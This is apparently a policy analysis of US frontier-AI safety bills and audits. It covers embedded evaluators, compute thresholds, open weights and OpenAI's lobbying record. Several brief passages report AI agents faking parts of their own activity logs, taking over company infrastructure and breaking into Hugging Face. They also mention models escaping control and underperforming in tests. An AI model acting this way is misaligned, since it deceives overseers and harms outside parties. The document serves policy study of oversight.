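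After learning of an incident, California's Office of Emergency Services could issue an order to contain it or to make the company disclose relevant information. Bonta has had to seek such information from OpenAI through subpoenas and a lawsuit. The orders could also suspend a model's training, use or release, Newsweek reports. The federal FRONTIER Act would reserve that power for an imminent catastrophic risk. AB 1 appears to set a lower bar, because an incident can require containment without threatening a catastrophe.

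A mistaken order could be expensive. Suspending the training run described earlier would leave about 35,000 chips idle, though the company could resume from a saved copy. Suspending a model already in use would also disrupt every business that relied on it. Moses observes that AI companies tend to oppose giving the government any power to shut down models on its own initiative, but expects some version of that power to pass anyway.

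The quality of these decisions would depend on the office's expertise. So far it has only had to apply SB 53's narrow definition of an incident, but an agency that can halt training would need staff who can judge a model's danger themselves. AB 1 also has a section on a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center, which might supply some of that staff.

### What the evaluators would need

Having the state assign evaluators would remove one of the main weaknesses of the Illinois audit, which is that developers can shop around for a lenient auditor. Choosing evaluators would still be hard, because few people are qualified and many of them have ties to AI companies. Assigning someone to a former employer's rival could be as awkward as assigning them to the former employer. According to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), a companion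 bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney would rely on outside evaluators established under an earlier law, presumably his own SB 813.

Bauer-Kahan's office describes the evaluators as state-assigned and independent, but its summary does not cover their pay, access or reporting lines. The bill has a separate section on logistics, and these details could determine how useful and independent the evaluators are in practice.

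How evaluators are paid affects their independence even when the state appoints them. The industry levy mentioned earlier would also be a suitable way to pay embedded evaluators. Paying them from the state's general budget would make their pay fully independent of the industry, but it would expose the scheme to budget cuts and might not attract people whom AI companies pay far more.

To be useful, an evaluator would need access to meetings as well as models. A log might show that staff ran a bioweapons test for four days, but they could have decided against three weeks in a conversation about the launch date. Anthropic's voluntary plan to host evaluators offers them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, which is a sensible benchmark. Even this access would have limits, since OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own activity logs, which might have fooled an evaluator along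 with the staff.

Confidentiality is harder to protect with embedded evaluators than in a yearly audit, because they would know what a company planned to release next month, while an auditor mostly learns what it did last year. Evaluators at different companies could help the state by comparing tests, but they could also unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. A workable rule would let them share everything relevant with the state and nothing with other developers. A confidentiality agreement that stopped evaluators from warning the state would defeat the purpose of embedding them.

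Whom evaluators report to matters most in the days before a release. If they had to report concerns to company managers first, a warning could reach the Office of Emergency Services after the model was on sale. The FRONTIER Act would have assessors send their reports to the company and the government at the same time. SB 1047 would have given the attorney general the unredacted audit report on request, according to the California Legislature, but only after the auditor had finished it. If evaluators under AB 1 could contact the state directly, they would not need the power to stop a release themselves, because the state might be able to stop it with an emergency order.

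### One model, from training to release

Suppose a developer covered by both AB 1 and the Illinois law trains a model in 2029. In its framework, it promises to test for bioweapons assistance before release, and its Illinois auditor reports every March. Bauer-Kahan told Newsweek that outsiders would evaluate models "at every step" from development to deployment, so under AB 1 an evaluator would already be at the company when training started.

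| Date | What happens | What an embedded evaluator could do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Training begins | Ask which dangerous abilities the company expects and when it will test for them |
| 20 April | Training ends | Check that the risk assessment is under way |
| 1 May | Staff start using the model to write code | Tell the state if the assessment is unfinished |
| 20 June | Managers cut the bioweapons test from three weeks to four days | Ask why, and warn the state |
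| 15 July | The company releases the model | Check that it is the version staff tested |

The Illinois auditor reports on 1 March 2030, ten months after staff began using the model and seven and a half months after its release. By then the company may have replaced the model. The auditor might not list the shortened test as a deviation, because a four-day test still took place before release.

A well-timed audit could do better. The period from first internal use to release lasts about 11 weeks. If an auditor spent six weeks at the company at a random time of year, the chance of some overlap would be about one in three:

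(11 + 6) / 52 ≈ 0.33

But the company helps to choose the dates, and would have little reason to invite an auditor in during its busiest weeks.

Keeping evaluators at a company all year need not take more staff time than yearly audits. In the earlier example of yearly audits, each of 15 developers had a team of six for half a year, or 45 person-years in total. The same 45 person-years would keep three evaluators at each company all year. However, three people would cover fewer specialities than six, and the state could not move them between companies as easily.

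Evaluators stationed inside companies might also lose their detachment. Someone who works beside a safety team will come to understand its constraints and may begin to accept them as excuses. A yearly auditor has fewer loyalties and can question accepted practices that look odd to an outsider. Illinois also makes companies publish a redacted version of the auditor's report, whereas an evaluator's warning to the state could stay private. Using both evaluators and auditors would address these weaknesses, especially if the state rotated the evaluators and the auditors could read their reports.

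### SB 27 and the pace of research

Under SB 27, developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would verify the figures, according to White in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

Counting chips is fairly easy, but classifying the work they did is harder. A company might use one training run to teach a model both to refuse requests about pathogens and to write better code. It could report all of that work as risk mitigation, all of it as research, or half as each. Without common accounting rules, evaluators could confirm every number in two companies' reports and still be unable to compare the reports.

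The bill goes well beyond transparency in what the state could do next. Newsweek reports that the Office of Emergency Services could:

- limit the computing power that developers devote to frontier research and development;
- delay or limit the internal use of models that automate AI research;
- make developers spend a minimum share of their computing power on reducing risk.

SB 53 requires a company to describe how it manages risk but doesn't limit how fast it works. SB 27 would let the state slow that work, even if the company had kept every commitment in its framework. CBS News' local television report *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) called these powers "speed limits".

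The state could intervene if it found that AI was advancing at a pace that threatened security or developers' ability to control their systems, Focal News reports. It would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Accounts differ on how much the bill would leave to the office's discretion. Mowshowitz says the bill itself would impose proportional limits, minimum safety spending and a delay before new models can do AI research, with stricter limits on speed or capability possible later.

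A proportional limit would let larger companies do more research. If the state capped research at 40% of a company's computing power, a developer with two million chips could use 800,000 for research, while one with 500,000 could use only 200,000. The larger company could also double its research by doubling its chips. An absolute limit would avoid this problem, but officials would have to decide how much research was safe, and there is no accepted way to do that.

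McNerney has proposed a temporary pause on developing self-improving AI, a blunter measure. His bills are part of a package that also covers safety standards and emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

### First reactions

Supporters mainly argued that action was urgent. Becker said companies had told him they were frightened of where AI was heading. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, said at the launch of SB 27 that companies were neglecting basic safety practices because none was willing to fall behind, White reports. Adler's point is a good argument for a rule that binds all companies, though California can bind only those within its jurisdiction.

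Several employees of AI companies publicly welcomed the bills. Mowshowitz lists OpenAI's Jason Wolfe, who supported both based on what he had heard, and Leo Gao, who was "very excited". Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, liked AB 1 but had mixed feelings about SB 27 because of its proportional limits. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the bills urgent and hoped Google would support them.

These were personal views, and Nanda's hope suggests Google had not yet taken a position. Microsoft came closer to making an official statement on the subject, but it did not address these bills. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, wrote that governments would need to define "the safe frontier for AI development in law" in 2027, and the company published a paper calling for government evaluation of advanced models and graduated safeguards on automated AI research.

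Mowshowitz endorsed both bills, but he expects AB 1 to need technical fixes and says SB 27's main provisions will face "some very good objections". A year earlier, he would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27 because he feared officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. He changed his mind because he thinks self-improving AI could be less than a year away, not because he now trusts the implementation. Readers who expect slower AI progress have good reason to share his earlier view.

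He also anticipates the complaint that the bills would entrench the leading companies, and replies that the main restrictions would fall on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This is a strong answer for SB 27, which would slow research at the companies that do the most of it. It is weaker for AB 1, because the strongest duties would begin at $100 million a year in research spending, and three resident evaluators would distract a company near that level much more than they would distract OpenAI.

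Another likely objection is that California would slow American companies but not their foreign rivals. Becker replies that nobody wins a race by building a system "we can neither understand nor control". That answers the objection only if the danger is as near as he believes. Developers might also move research out of California, or challenge the state's power to regulate research done elsewhere. Congress could preempt some or all of these rules.

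The politics in Sacramento look favourable. Newsom and his successor, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, both back new rules, and legislators introduced more than a dozen AI bills on the session's first day, including one that would make developers criminally liable if their models escape human control, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026).

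Moses points out that California laws ordinarily take effect the January after they pass, and that a faster start usually needs an urgency clause and a two-thirds vote. Without an urgency clause, AB 1 and SB 27 could not take effect before January 2028. That may be after full recursive self-improvement begins, which Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, thinks could happen in 2027.

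## Which developers and models the rules should cover

California's AB 1 would change both who has to comply with SB 53 and what they have to do. It would lower the compute threshold for a frontier model from 10^26 operations to 10^25, according to Mowshowitz, and measure a company's size by its research spending instead of its revenue. Ziosi and colleagues list the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

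### The tests side by side

All the laws and bills below use training compute to decide which models they cover. Most also use revenue or spending to decide which companies have the heaviest duties.

| Law or bill | Model test | Company test for the heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, or fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million | None |
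| SB 53, California | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
| RAISE Act, New York | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million a year |
| SB 315, Illinois | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million a year |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25, or designation by the AI Office | None |
| FRONTIER Act, large | More than 10^26 | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI |
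| FRONTIER Act, very large | More than 10^26 | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI |
| AB 1, California | 10^25 | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |

SB 53's revenue figure includes the revenue of a company's affiliates, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. CSIS reports that the EU also has basic documentation and copyright duties that start at 10^23 operations.

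Two invented companies show how much the choice of test matters. Alder earns $300 million a year and has spent $2 billion on AI over three years. Its largest model took 2 × 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Birch trained a model from scratch with 5 × 10^25 operations and published the weights. It spends $150 million a year on frontier research. Both companies offer their models in Europe and throughout the United States.

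| Law or bill | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | All duties, including a yearly audit | None |
| SB 53 | Basic transparency report and incident reports | None |
| RAISE Act | None | None |
| SB 315 | Basic duties, but no audit | None |
| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties |
| FRONTIER Act | Framework and yearly compliance audit | None |
| AB 1 | All duties, including an embedded evaluator, if over $100 million a year goes to frontier research | All duties, including an embedded evaluator |

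Alder has spent more than twice what it earned, so it looks small by revenue and large by spending. Its revenue would have to grow by more than two-thirds before Illinois required an audit, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require one every year. Birch could earn $50 billion a year and still have no duties under the three state laws or the FRONTIER Act, because its model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

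### Frontier models below the threshold

The main evidence against the 10^26 threshold is Kaplan's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, fell below it. Many used "considerably less" compute. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the total includes post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below the threshold, but thought Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could still be above it.

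Some competitors use far more. In December, Our World in Data put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, the highest figure for any model. About half of the notable models in that database, including many of the newest leading ones, have no figure. In May 2026, CSIS counted only three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about 15 between 10^25 and 10^26.

Most of a developer's duties under SB 53 depend on whether a given model meets the threshold for a frontier model. If Opus 4.8 is below that threshold, Anthropic could release it without a transparency report and would have no duty under SB 53 to report losing control of it, even if someone died as a result.

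Applying a test to the developer as well as the model does not close this gap. Anthropic is a large developer if at least one of its models exceeds the threshold, but its framework only has to cover its frontier models. The FRONTIER Act's framework also applies to "each frontier model" of a developer (U.S. House of Representatives). These laws would not cover a company that kept all its models below 10^26 operations, however large it was.

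A law could instead cover every general-purpose model from any company that spends enough on AI. It would then apply to efficient models regardless of their training compute. It would also apply to many harmless models, such as small ones for phones, so it would need a quick way to exempt them. The European code's exception for models that are "similarly safe" to an older one could be a starting point.

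AB 1's lower threshold would help, but perhaps not for long. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third every year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would then take:

- 3.3 × 10^25 after one year;
- 1.1 × 10^25 after two years;
- 3.7 × 10^24 after three years.

On that assumption, AB 1 would start to miss such models in the third year. Meanwhile, Our World in Data estimates that the compute used for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, so ordinary models will increasingly pass any fixed threshold. The same threshold can therefore become too strict for some companies and too lenient for others.

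David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, raised the first of these concerns in October about a draft federal bill with a 10^25 threshold. He warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A rough calculation supports him. With the chips described earlier, which perform 10^15 operations a second and spend 40% of their time on useful work, a run of 10^25 operations takes:

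10^25 / (10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 7 million chip-hours

At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that costs about $14 million, which a well-funded startup could afford. But the rules can exempt that startup from the heaviest duties by also testing for company size, as AB 1 would.

Officials' powers to correct an outdated threshold differ widely under these three measures. California's *SB 1047* would have had a state agency update the definition of a covered model every year. SB 53 only has California's Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature, by January 2027 and annually after that, according to a California Legislature analysis. The EU's AI Office can designate a model that poses systemic risk even if it is below the threshold.

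The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise its thresholds but not lower them. The bill lists advances in algorithmic efficiency among the factors to consider, although greater efficiency is normally a reason to lower a compute threshold. Because the bill would also stop states from imposing similar duties, a state could probably do little about dangerous models below the 10^26 threshold.

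### Capability, spending and revenue

Capability is closer to what legislators worry about. A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, would have a new state commission set a capability threshold. Companies would also have to meet tests of scale, according to a letter from the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) to the attorney general. The tests include a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, and more than 500 AI staff.

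However, nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists, so a capability test is a poor trigger for duties that should begin before training. A company could also avoid the threshold by testing its model half-heartedly, or the model might perform below its ability in the tests. Fixed tests stop identifying the most advanced models once every new model passes them. Brundage and colleagues' definition, any system no more than a year behind the best, keeps up with the field, but it would stop covering a model that can help someone make a pathogen once that model fell more than a year behind, even though it would be just as dangerous.

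Kaplan discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a raw model predicts text before developers turn it into an assistant. Unlike compute, loss reflects improvements in training methods. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that companies use it, along with other measurements, to set common limits on their models. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it ignores the reinforcement learning that comes later, so a developer could stop just short of a limit on loss and put its remaining compute into that stage.

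Spending is easier to check than capability because companies already keep accounts, but the total depends on which costs are included. Michigan's H.B. 4668 would cover developers that spend more than $5 million on compute for one model and more than $100 million on models over 12 months. CSIS thinks the bill's sponsors had DeepSeek-R1 in mind, a Chinese model that reportedly cost $6 million. Its full cost, including the experiments that led to it, seems to have been much higher.

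The FRONTIER Act's definition of AI spending includes security and evaluation, so a company just below the $1 billion threshold could cross it by testing its models more thoroughly. The bill also counts spending by affiliates, but defines them as companies controlled "through an intermediary". Read literally, that leaves out a subsidiary the developer owns directly. This looks like a drafting mistake, and Congress should fix it before a company moves its research into such a subsidiary.

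Dollar thresholds also exclude larger training runs as computing gets cheaper. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million. If the price fell below $1.44, the same run would cost less than $100 million and SB 1047 would no longer have covered it.

Revenue is the easiest figure to verify but the weakest indicator of danger. A company could raise billions from investors, train a powerful model for its own use and sell nothing. It would count as small under SB 53. Neither level of the FRONTIER Act would apply to it, even if it had spent $20 billion, because each level requires revenue as well as spending. AB 1's spending test would cover it. Few companies would give up hundreds of millions of dollars in sales to avoid an audit, but a company years from having a product could avoid one without giving up anything.

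The FRONTIER Act's heavier duties apply only to developers that meet all three of its tests, so a developer can avoid those duties by failing any one test. The rules would be harder to evade if some of the tests were alternatives. For example, a law could cover any developer that spends $1 billion over three years, plus any smaller developer whose model shows a specified dangerous capability.

### Use inside the company

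Every frontier developer runs models that the public has never seen. An unreleased model took part in the Hugging Face break-in, and State Senator Scott Wiener called SB 53's failure to cover that attack a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Staff can give an internal model access to code, computing power and company secrets that no customer would get, so rules that apply only after release can leave the riskiest period unexamined.

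SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both cover part of this period. Under both, a company counts as a frontier developer once it has "initiated the training" of a frontier model. A large developer must explain in its framework how it uses risk assessments to decide whether to release a model or use it internally. Under SB 53, the state must also receive the regular summaries described earlier. AB 1 would go further by requiring the risk assessment itself before internal use.

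Developers can reasonably object to assessing every version of a model, because research produces many versions and they soon discard most of them. If each version needed a two-week assessment, 50 versions would need 100 weeks of testing. That could delay safety research as well as other work, and reports on unfinished models would give thieves and competitors more to steal.

These are good reasons to limit which internal uses trigger an assessment. A rule could require one when staff first use a model for ordinary work, or before the model gets tools that could affect systems outside the test environment. That would exempt most experiments. Exempting all internal use is much harder to defend now that an internal test has led to an attack on another company.

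### Open weights

Birch's model raises a different problem, because the company can't withdraw it or stop others from removing its safeguards. Assessing it before publication is therefore more important than for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, where the developer can add a filter after release. The FRONTIER Act partly accounts for this by treating the release of a model's weights as a possible "substantial modification", so a company that published the weights of a frontier model it already sold might have to make a new disclosure.

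The case for lighter rules is that open models let universities, small firms and independent safety researchers work without needing permission from a few companies. They also let outsiders check a developer's claims without asking for access. If liability or a shutdown duty they could not meet led American developers to stop releasing open models, users could switch to Chinese ones, which an American state would find harder to regulate.

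These arguments are strong against rules that require a developer to control every copy of a model, but weaker against a duty to test the model, publish the results and explain the risks of releasing it. Birch could do all of that as easily as a closed developer. The AI Act takes roughly this approach. It exempts open-source developers from some basic documentation requirements unless their models pose systemic risk.

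The Claude figures make the question more urgent. backslashN worries that if frontier models need fewer than 10^26 operations, agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters may miss dangerous models. Publishing weights would make monitoring even less effective, because someone who starts with Birch's model doesn't have to repeat its training.

### Small developers

Wiener, SB 53's sponsor, tried to answer Governor Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 overlooked small developers. The bill requires transparency reports from all frontier developers, not just large ones, according to MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again*. This covers a small company with a very large model, such as Alder. But Newsom's veto message was about smaller, specialised models, which SB 53 leaves out. Yet according to the bill's own findings, smaller companies, or models behind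 the frontier, may pose a catastrophic risk in future (AGORA).

Legislators had practical reasons for sparing small companies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists a higher revenue threshold among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opposition. Audits also take a larger share of a small company's revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the cheapest kind of audit costs up to $600,000, which is 0.2% of Alder's yearly revenue but 6% of the revenue of a startup earning $10 million. If dangerous abilities first appear in the largest companies' models, rules for those companies should also give the state some warning before smaller companies catch up.

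That warning could be short, because a small company can copy a better model's abilities through distillation, training its own model on the other model's answers. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, but legislators removed the provision. CSIS notes that a rule naming only one technique would have missed small, powerful models that developers made in other ways.

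Small developers are likely to have fewer security staff, and stolen weights are just as dangerous whoever trained the model. It is sensible to exempt these developers from yearly audits, but exempting them from reporting a theft or a loss of control would save them very little and could cause the state to miss the first sign that a dangerous ability has spread beyond the leading companies.

### Catastrophes and everyday harms

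American legislators have limited these laws to a narrow set of disasters. SB 1047 would have set the threshold for some kinds of incident at $500 million in damage, while SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. SB 53 covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the FRONTIER Act adds help with cyber weapons.

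Supporters of this limit can argue that advance rules matter most for catastrophes, because no lawsuit can repair the damage afterwards. Courts and regulators already deal with fraud, discrimination and defective products. A framework that covered every harm would also be longer and vaguer, and its auditors would need to know about hiring and children's mental health as well as pathogens.

The opposing case is that everyday harms are happening now and can together do more damage than a single disaster. Suppose a chatbot gives wrong drug doses and contributes to 5,000 deaths in separate homes over a year. None of these incidents would reach SB 53's threshold, so the developer would not have to report any of them as a catastrophe. The company might be the only organisation with enough conversations to see the pattern. Under the European code, a signatory would have to report the first death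 within 10 days of learning that its model was involved.

The European approach is better at revealing such patterns, but a compute threshold is a poor way to decide who should report them. A cheap model with 100 million users can do far more everyday harm than a frontier model that only a few laboratories use. Rules for everyday harms would work better if they depended on how many people use a model and what they use it for, which is a reason to put those rules in a separate law.

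## How OpenAI came to support mandatory audits

OpenAI called for outside audits three years before it endorsed a bill that required them. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable AI models, set safety standards, and require independent experts to audit compliance. Under his proposal, the agency could revoke a company's licence. For most of the next three years, OpenAI instead argued that states should leave regulation of frontier models to the federal government. In May 2026 it endorsed the Illinois audit bill.

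### Relief from state laws, 2025

By early 2025 the leading AI companies had stopped asking for regulation and were talking about growth and competition with China, according to Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025). That March, OpenAI proposed to the White House that companies get relief from state AI laws if they voluntarily cooperate with the federal government. OpenAI had at least argued in its 2024 letter opposing SB 1047 that federal agencies should handle the risks.

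OpenAI made a similar proposal to California while legislators were debating SB 53. On 11 August, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, sent Governor Newsom a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). He asked the state to treat developers as already complying with its requirements if they signed the European code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI, which tests models for the Commerce Department. Lehane argued that these bodies could do safety reviews that "a state simply cannot do". He also wanted California to exempt smaller developers.

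Accounts of OpenAI's position on SB 53 conflict. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) lists SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported". The Next Web calls it a law that OpenAI "once fought", and in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that the company lobbied against it.

The August letter does not name SB 53 or ask Newsom to veto anything. But OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the European code and had committed to work with CAISI, so it would have qualified for the exemption immediately. California might then have been unable to make OpenAI publish a framework or report incidents to the state. An agreement with CAISI alone would have been enough to qualify, even if it covered only tests for national security risks and required the company to publish nothing.

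The press accounts are therefore more accurate, although the letter was an attempt to avoid the bill's requirements rather than to defeat the bill. OpenAI's claim of support fits its later position better. Bordelon (2026), in *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, reports that California and New York passed laws largely reflecting OpenAI's preferences after "substantial input" from its lobbyists. He also reports that OpenAI subpoenaed Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, one of SB 53's sponsors, over his work on the law.

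### From a liability shield to an audit bill

Munis (2026) reported that in April 2026 OpenAI backed a different Illinois bill, SB 3444, which Anthropic opposed. The bill would have shielded developers from liability if they met basic transparency requirements. Quartz (2026) reported that it covered models trained with more than $100 million in computing, and that OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer testified for it, arguing against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements".

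Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI called SB 3444 a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time", according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. In mid-May, Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that OpenAI did not support the liability shield. She said the company had backed the bill because it contributed to a common approach, and had been "silent" on liability. Her account is hard to accept at face value because the bill's sponsor had described it as "an initiative of OpenAI".

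OpenAI endorsed SB 315, the audit bill, the same week. Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, gave a statement of support to Capitol News Illinois on 13 May (Moore, 2026, *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations*). She said OpenAI wanted national standards, but that without federal action the state laws were creating "a de facto nationwide approach". Transformer believed this was the first time the company had endorsed third-party audits in a state bill. Calvin, still a critic, was pleasantly surprised, according to Bordelon's Politico article.

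The bill was then in its first full draft, and legislators had not yet delayed the audits or restricted officials' access to the reports. OpenAI therefore publicly supported a stricter audit requirement than the one that became law, although its lobbyists may have known that changes were coming.

### What an auditor of OpenAI would check

On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets its legal obligations. The document serves as OpenAI's frontier AI framework under SB 53 and as the public summary that the European code requires. If OpenAI also uses it in Illinois, auditors will compare the company's conduct with it.

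Some of the framework's commitments are firm enough to audit. Covered models undergo evaluations before release, and OpenAI does not release a model whose remaining risk is too high unless it adds safeguards. The framework describes three tiers of capability for each of cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. A model reaches the second biological and chemical tier, for example, if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. An auditor could ask for the test results and the reasoning for placing a model in a tier.

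The section on outside experts is much weaker. OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", including independent evaluators, so it could consult nobody and still comply.

Coverage of internal use is also uncertain. The framework applies to models OpenAI has released and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. An auditor and OpenAI could disagree about whether the framework covers an unreleased model in a hacking test.

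OpenAI also kept its older Preparedness Framework, which covers practices beyond what the law requires. Having two documents could narrow an audit, because the Illinois auditor checks the legally required framework. The outcome of a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex might depend largely on which document contained the promise, although a materially false statement about catastrophic risk would be unlawful in either.

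### Reverse federalism and the June blueprint

Lehane calls OpenAI's strategy "reverse federalism". Large states would pass similar laws until they amounted to a national standard, which Congress would then adopt in place of the state laws. He told Bordelon that he modelled the plan on the technology industry's campaign for near-identical state privacy laws. Privacy advocates saw those laws as giveaways, particularly because they prevented people from suing over violations. Lehane said OpenAI was asking for relatively strong rules this time. By September, the company was adding people from Amazon and Meta to its state policy team, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026).

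The federal half of the plan is in OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint dated 2 June. OpenAI asks Congress to require three outside checks:

- a yearly audit of each large developer's compliance with safety requirements, including its own framework, internal controls and governance;
- periodic technical assessments by organisations that CAISI has certified, for developers above certain capability thresholds;
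- a CAISI evaluation of each of the most capable models before public release.

The technical assessments would cover much more than an Illinois audit. Assessors would examine models in use inside the company, the security of frontier models, internal monitoring, and whether safeguards work. They would also measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. OpenAI would build on the three states' laws and add whistleblower protection, which New York's law lacks. It also says liability rules should not give companies "blanket safe harbors", a clear change from the bill it backed in April.

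Khan (2026) argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, that the order in which these pieces are put in place matters most. Congress can displace state laws in a day, but developing test methods and training enough certified assessors could take years. OpenAI proposes preemption "with this comprehensive federal framework in place", which could mean once Congress has passed the framework or once it is working. If preemption begins at passage, SB 53 could be displaced before the federal framework is working, much as it could under the FRONTIER Act.

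Khan also questions the plan to build a market of private assessors. Such markets make sense when there are too many assessments for a government to handle, but she counts only about five frontier developers. Government staff could assess them directly, without taking fees from the companies. The government would have to hire scarce experts to do this, but it would also need such experts to certify and supervise private assessors.

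### OpenAI's requests after the Hugging Face break-in

On 15 July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) named independent audits as a core element that states should adopt, along with published safety frameworks and incident reports. The next day, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to improve cybersecurity throughout development. The Next Web reported that OpenAI was the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law. In June, OpenAI had proposed incident reports only for "deployed models", which would exclude unreleased models such as one of the two involved in the break-in.

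The August request defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* reports that OpenAI's agents had taken over some of the company's own infrastructure weeks before the Hugging Face attack. That takeover alone would not meet the definition, because it had no outside victim. In September, Lehane said OpenAI wanted California to require prompt written notice to the affected parties. Hugging Face would have received a notice under that rule, but the state might not have. Lehane also supported federal reporting of other serious incidents, though OpenAI was still working out which ones.

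On 9 September OpenAI endorsed SB 813 and AB 1405, California's laws on who may audit AI companies. This was a modest commitment, since the legislature had already passed both bills and neither makes audits mandatory. OpenAI also said it supported independent audits in a bill under consideration in Massachusetts.

OpenAI's next endorsement could place much heavier demands on it. At a meeting with lawmakers in Washington, Lehane backed the FRONTIER Act's proposal for independent reviews of the largest AI companies, CBS News reported on 15 September in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Under that bill, a licensed assessor would judge at least every six months whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough. CBS News called this the first time the company had supported a federal mandate for third-party assessment, but OpenAI had already proposed one in its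 June blueprint. The new step was to support such a mandate in a specific bill.

### What OpenAI still resists

OpenAI's June blueprint would give the government less power over releases than Altman's 2023 licensing plan would have. CAISI could test a model and recommend safeguards but could not "approve or block" its release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

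If companies submitted 12 models in a year and CAISI had enough staff to finish only eight evaluations on time, the other four could go on sale without a completed evaluation. Khan points out that the requirement would be weakest when the agency was busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. OpenAI's approach prevents one understaffed office from delaying the whole industry. But publicity and lawsuits are poor substitutes for a veto when the danger is a catastrophe, because they can't undo the harm.

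OpenAI's position on this may be changing. In September, Lehane wrote that governments should set shared safety standards for when development should "slow or stop", but he did not say who would enforce them. OpenAI supports parts of the FRONTIER Act, but not necessarily the bill's emergency orders.

The company also opposes technical reviews by states. In July Lehane argued that states should not have to manage major national security risks or conduct "highly technical reviews", since federal experts have more resources and access to classified systems. This argument is good for weapons tests that depend on classified information. It is weaker for investigating whether staff shortened a test or an agent escaped, which requires access to the company more than to classified information. OpenAI accepted California's scheme for designating assessors, but as a second-best option while Congress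 failed to act. Assigning evaluators to developers, as California's ASSURE Act would do, looks much closer to the state reviews Lehane opposed.

OpenAI does not want states to add much to the common set of rules, and it does not want frontier safety laws to restrict open models. Judging by The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, OpenAI's position seems to depend on which state rules are at issue, not on whether states regulate at all. The article contrasts OpenAI's support for the California bills with the campaign against state AI rules by Leading the Future, a political fund that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally backs. OpenAI had distanced itself from the fund in May, according to Transformer.

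### Explanations and the order of events

The dates rule out some simple explanations for the change.

| 2026 | OpenAI's position | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| April | Backs the Illinois liability shield bill | Anthropic and legal experts criticise the bill |
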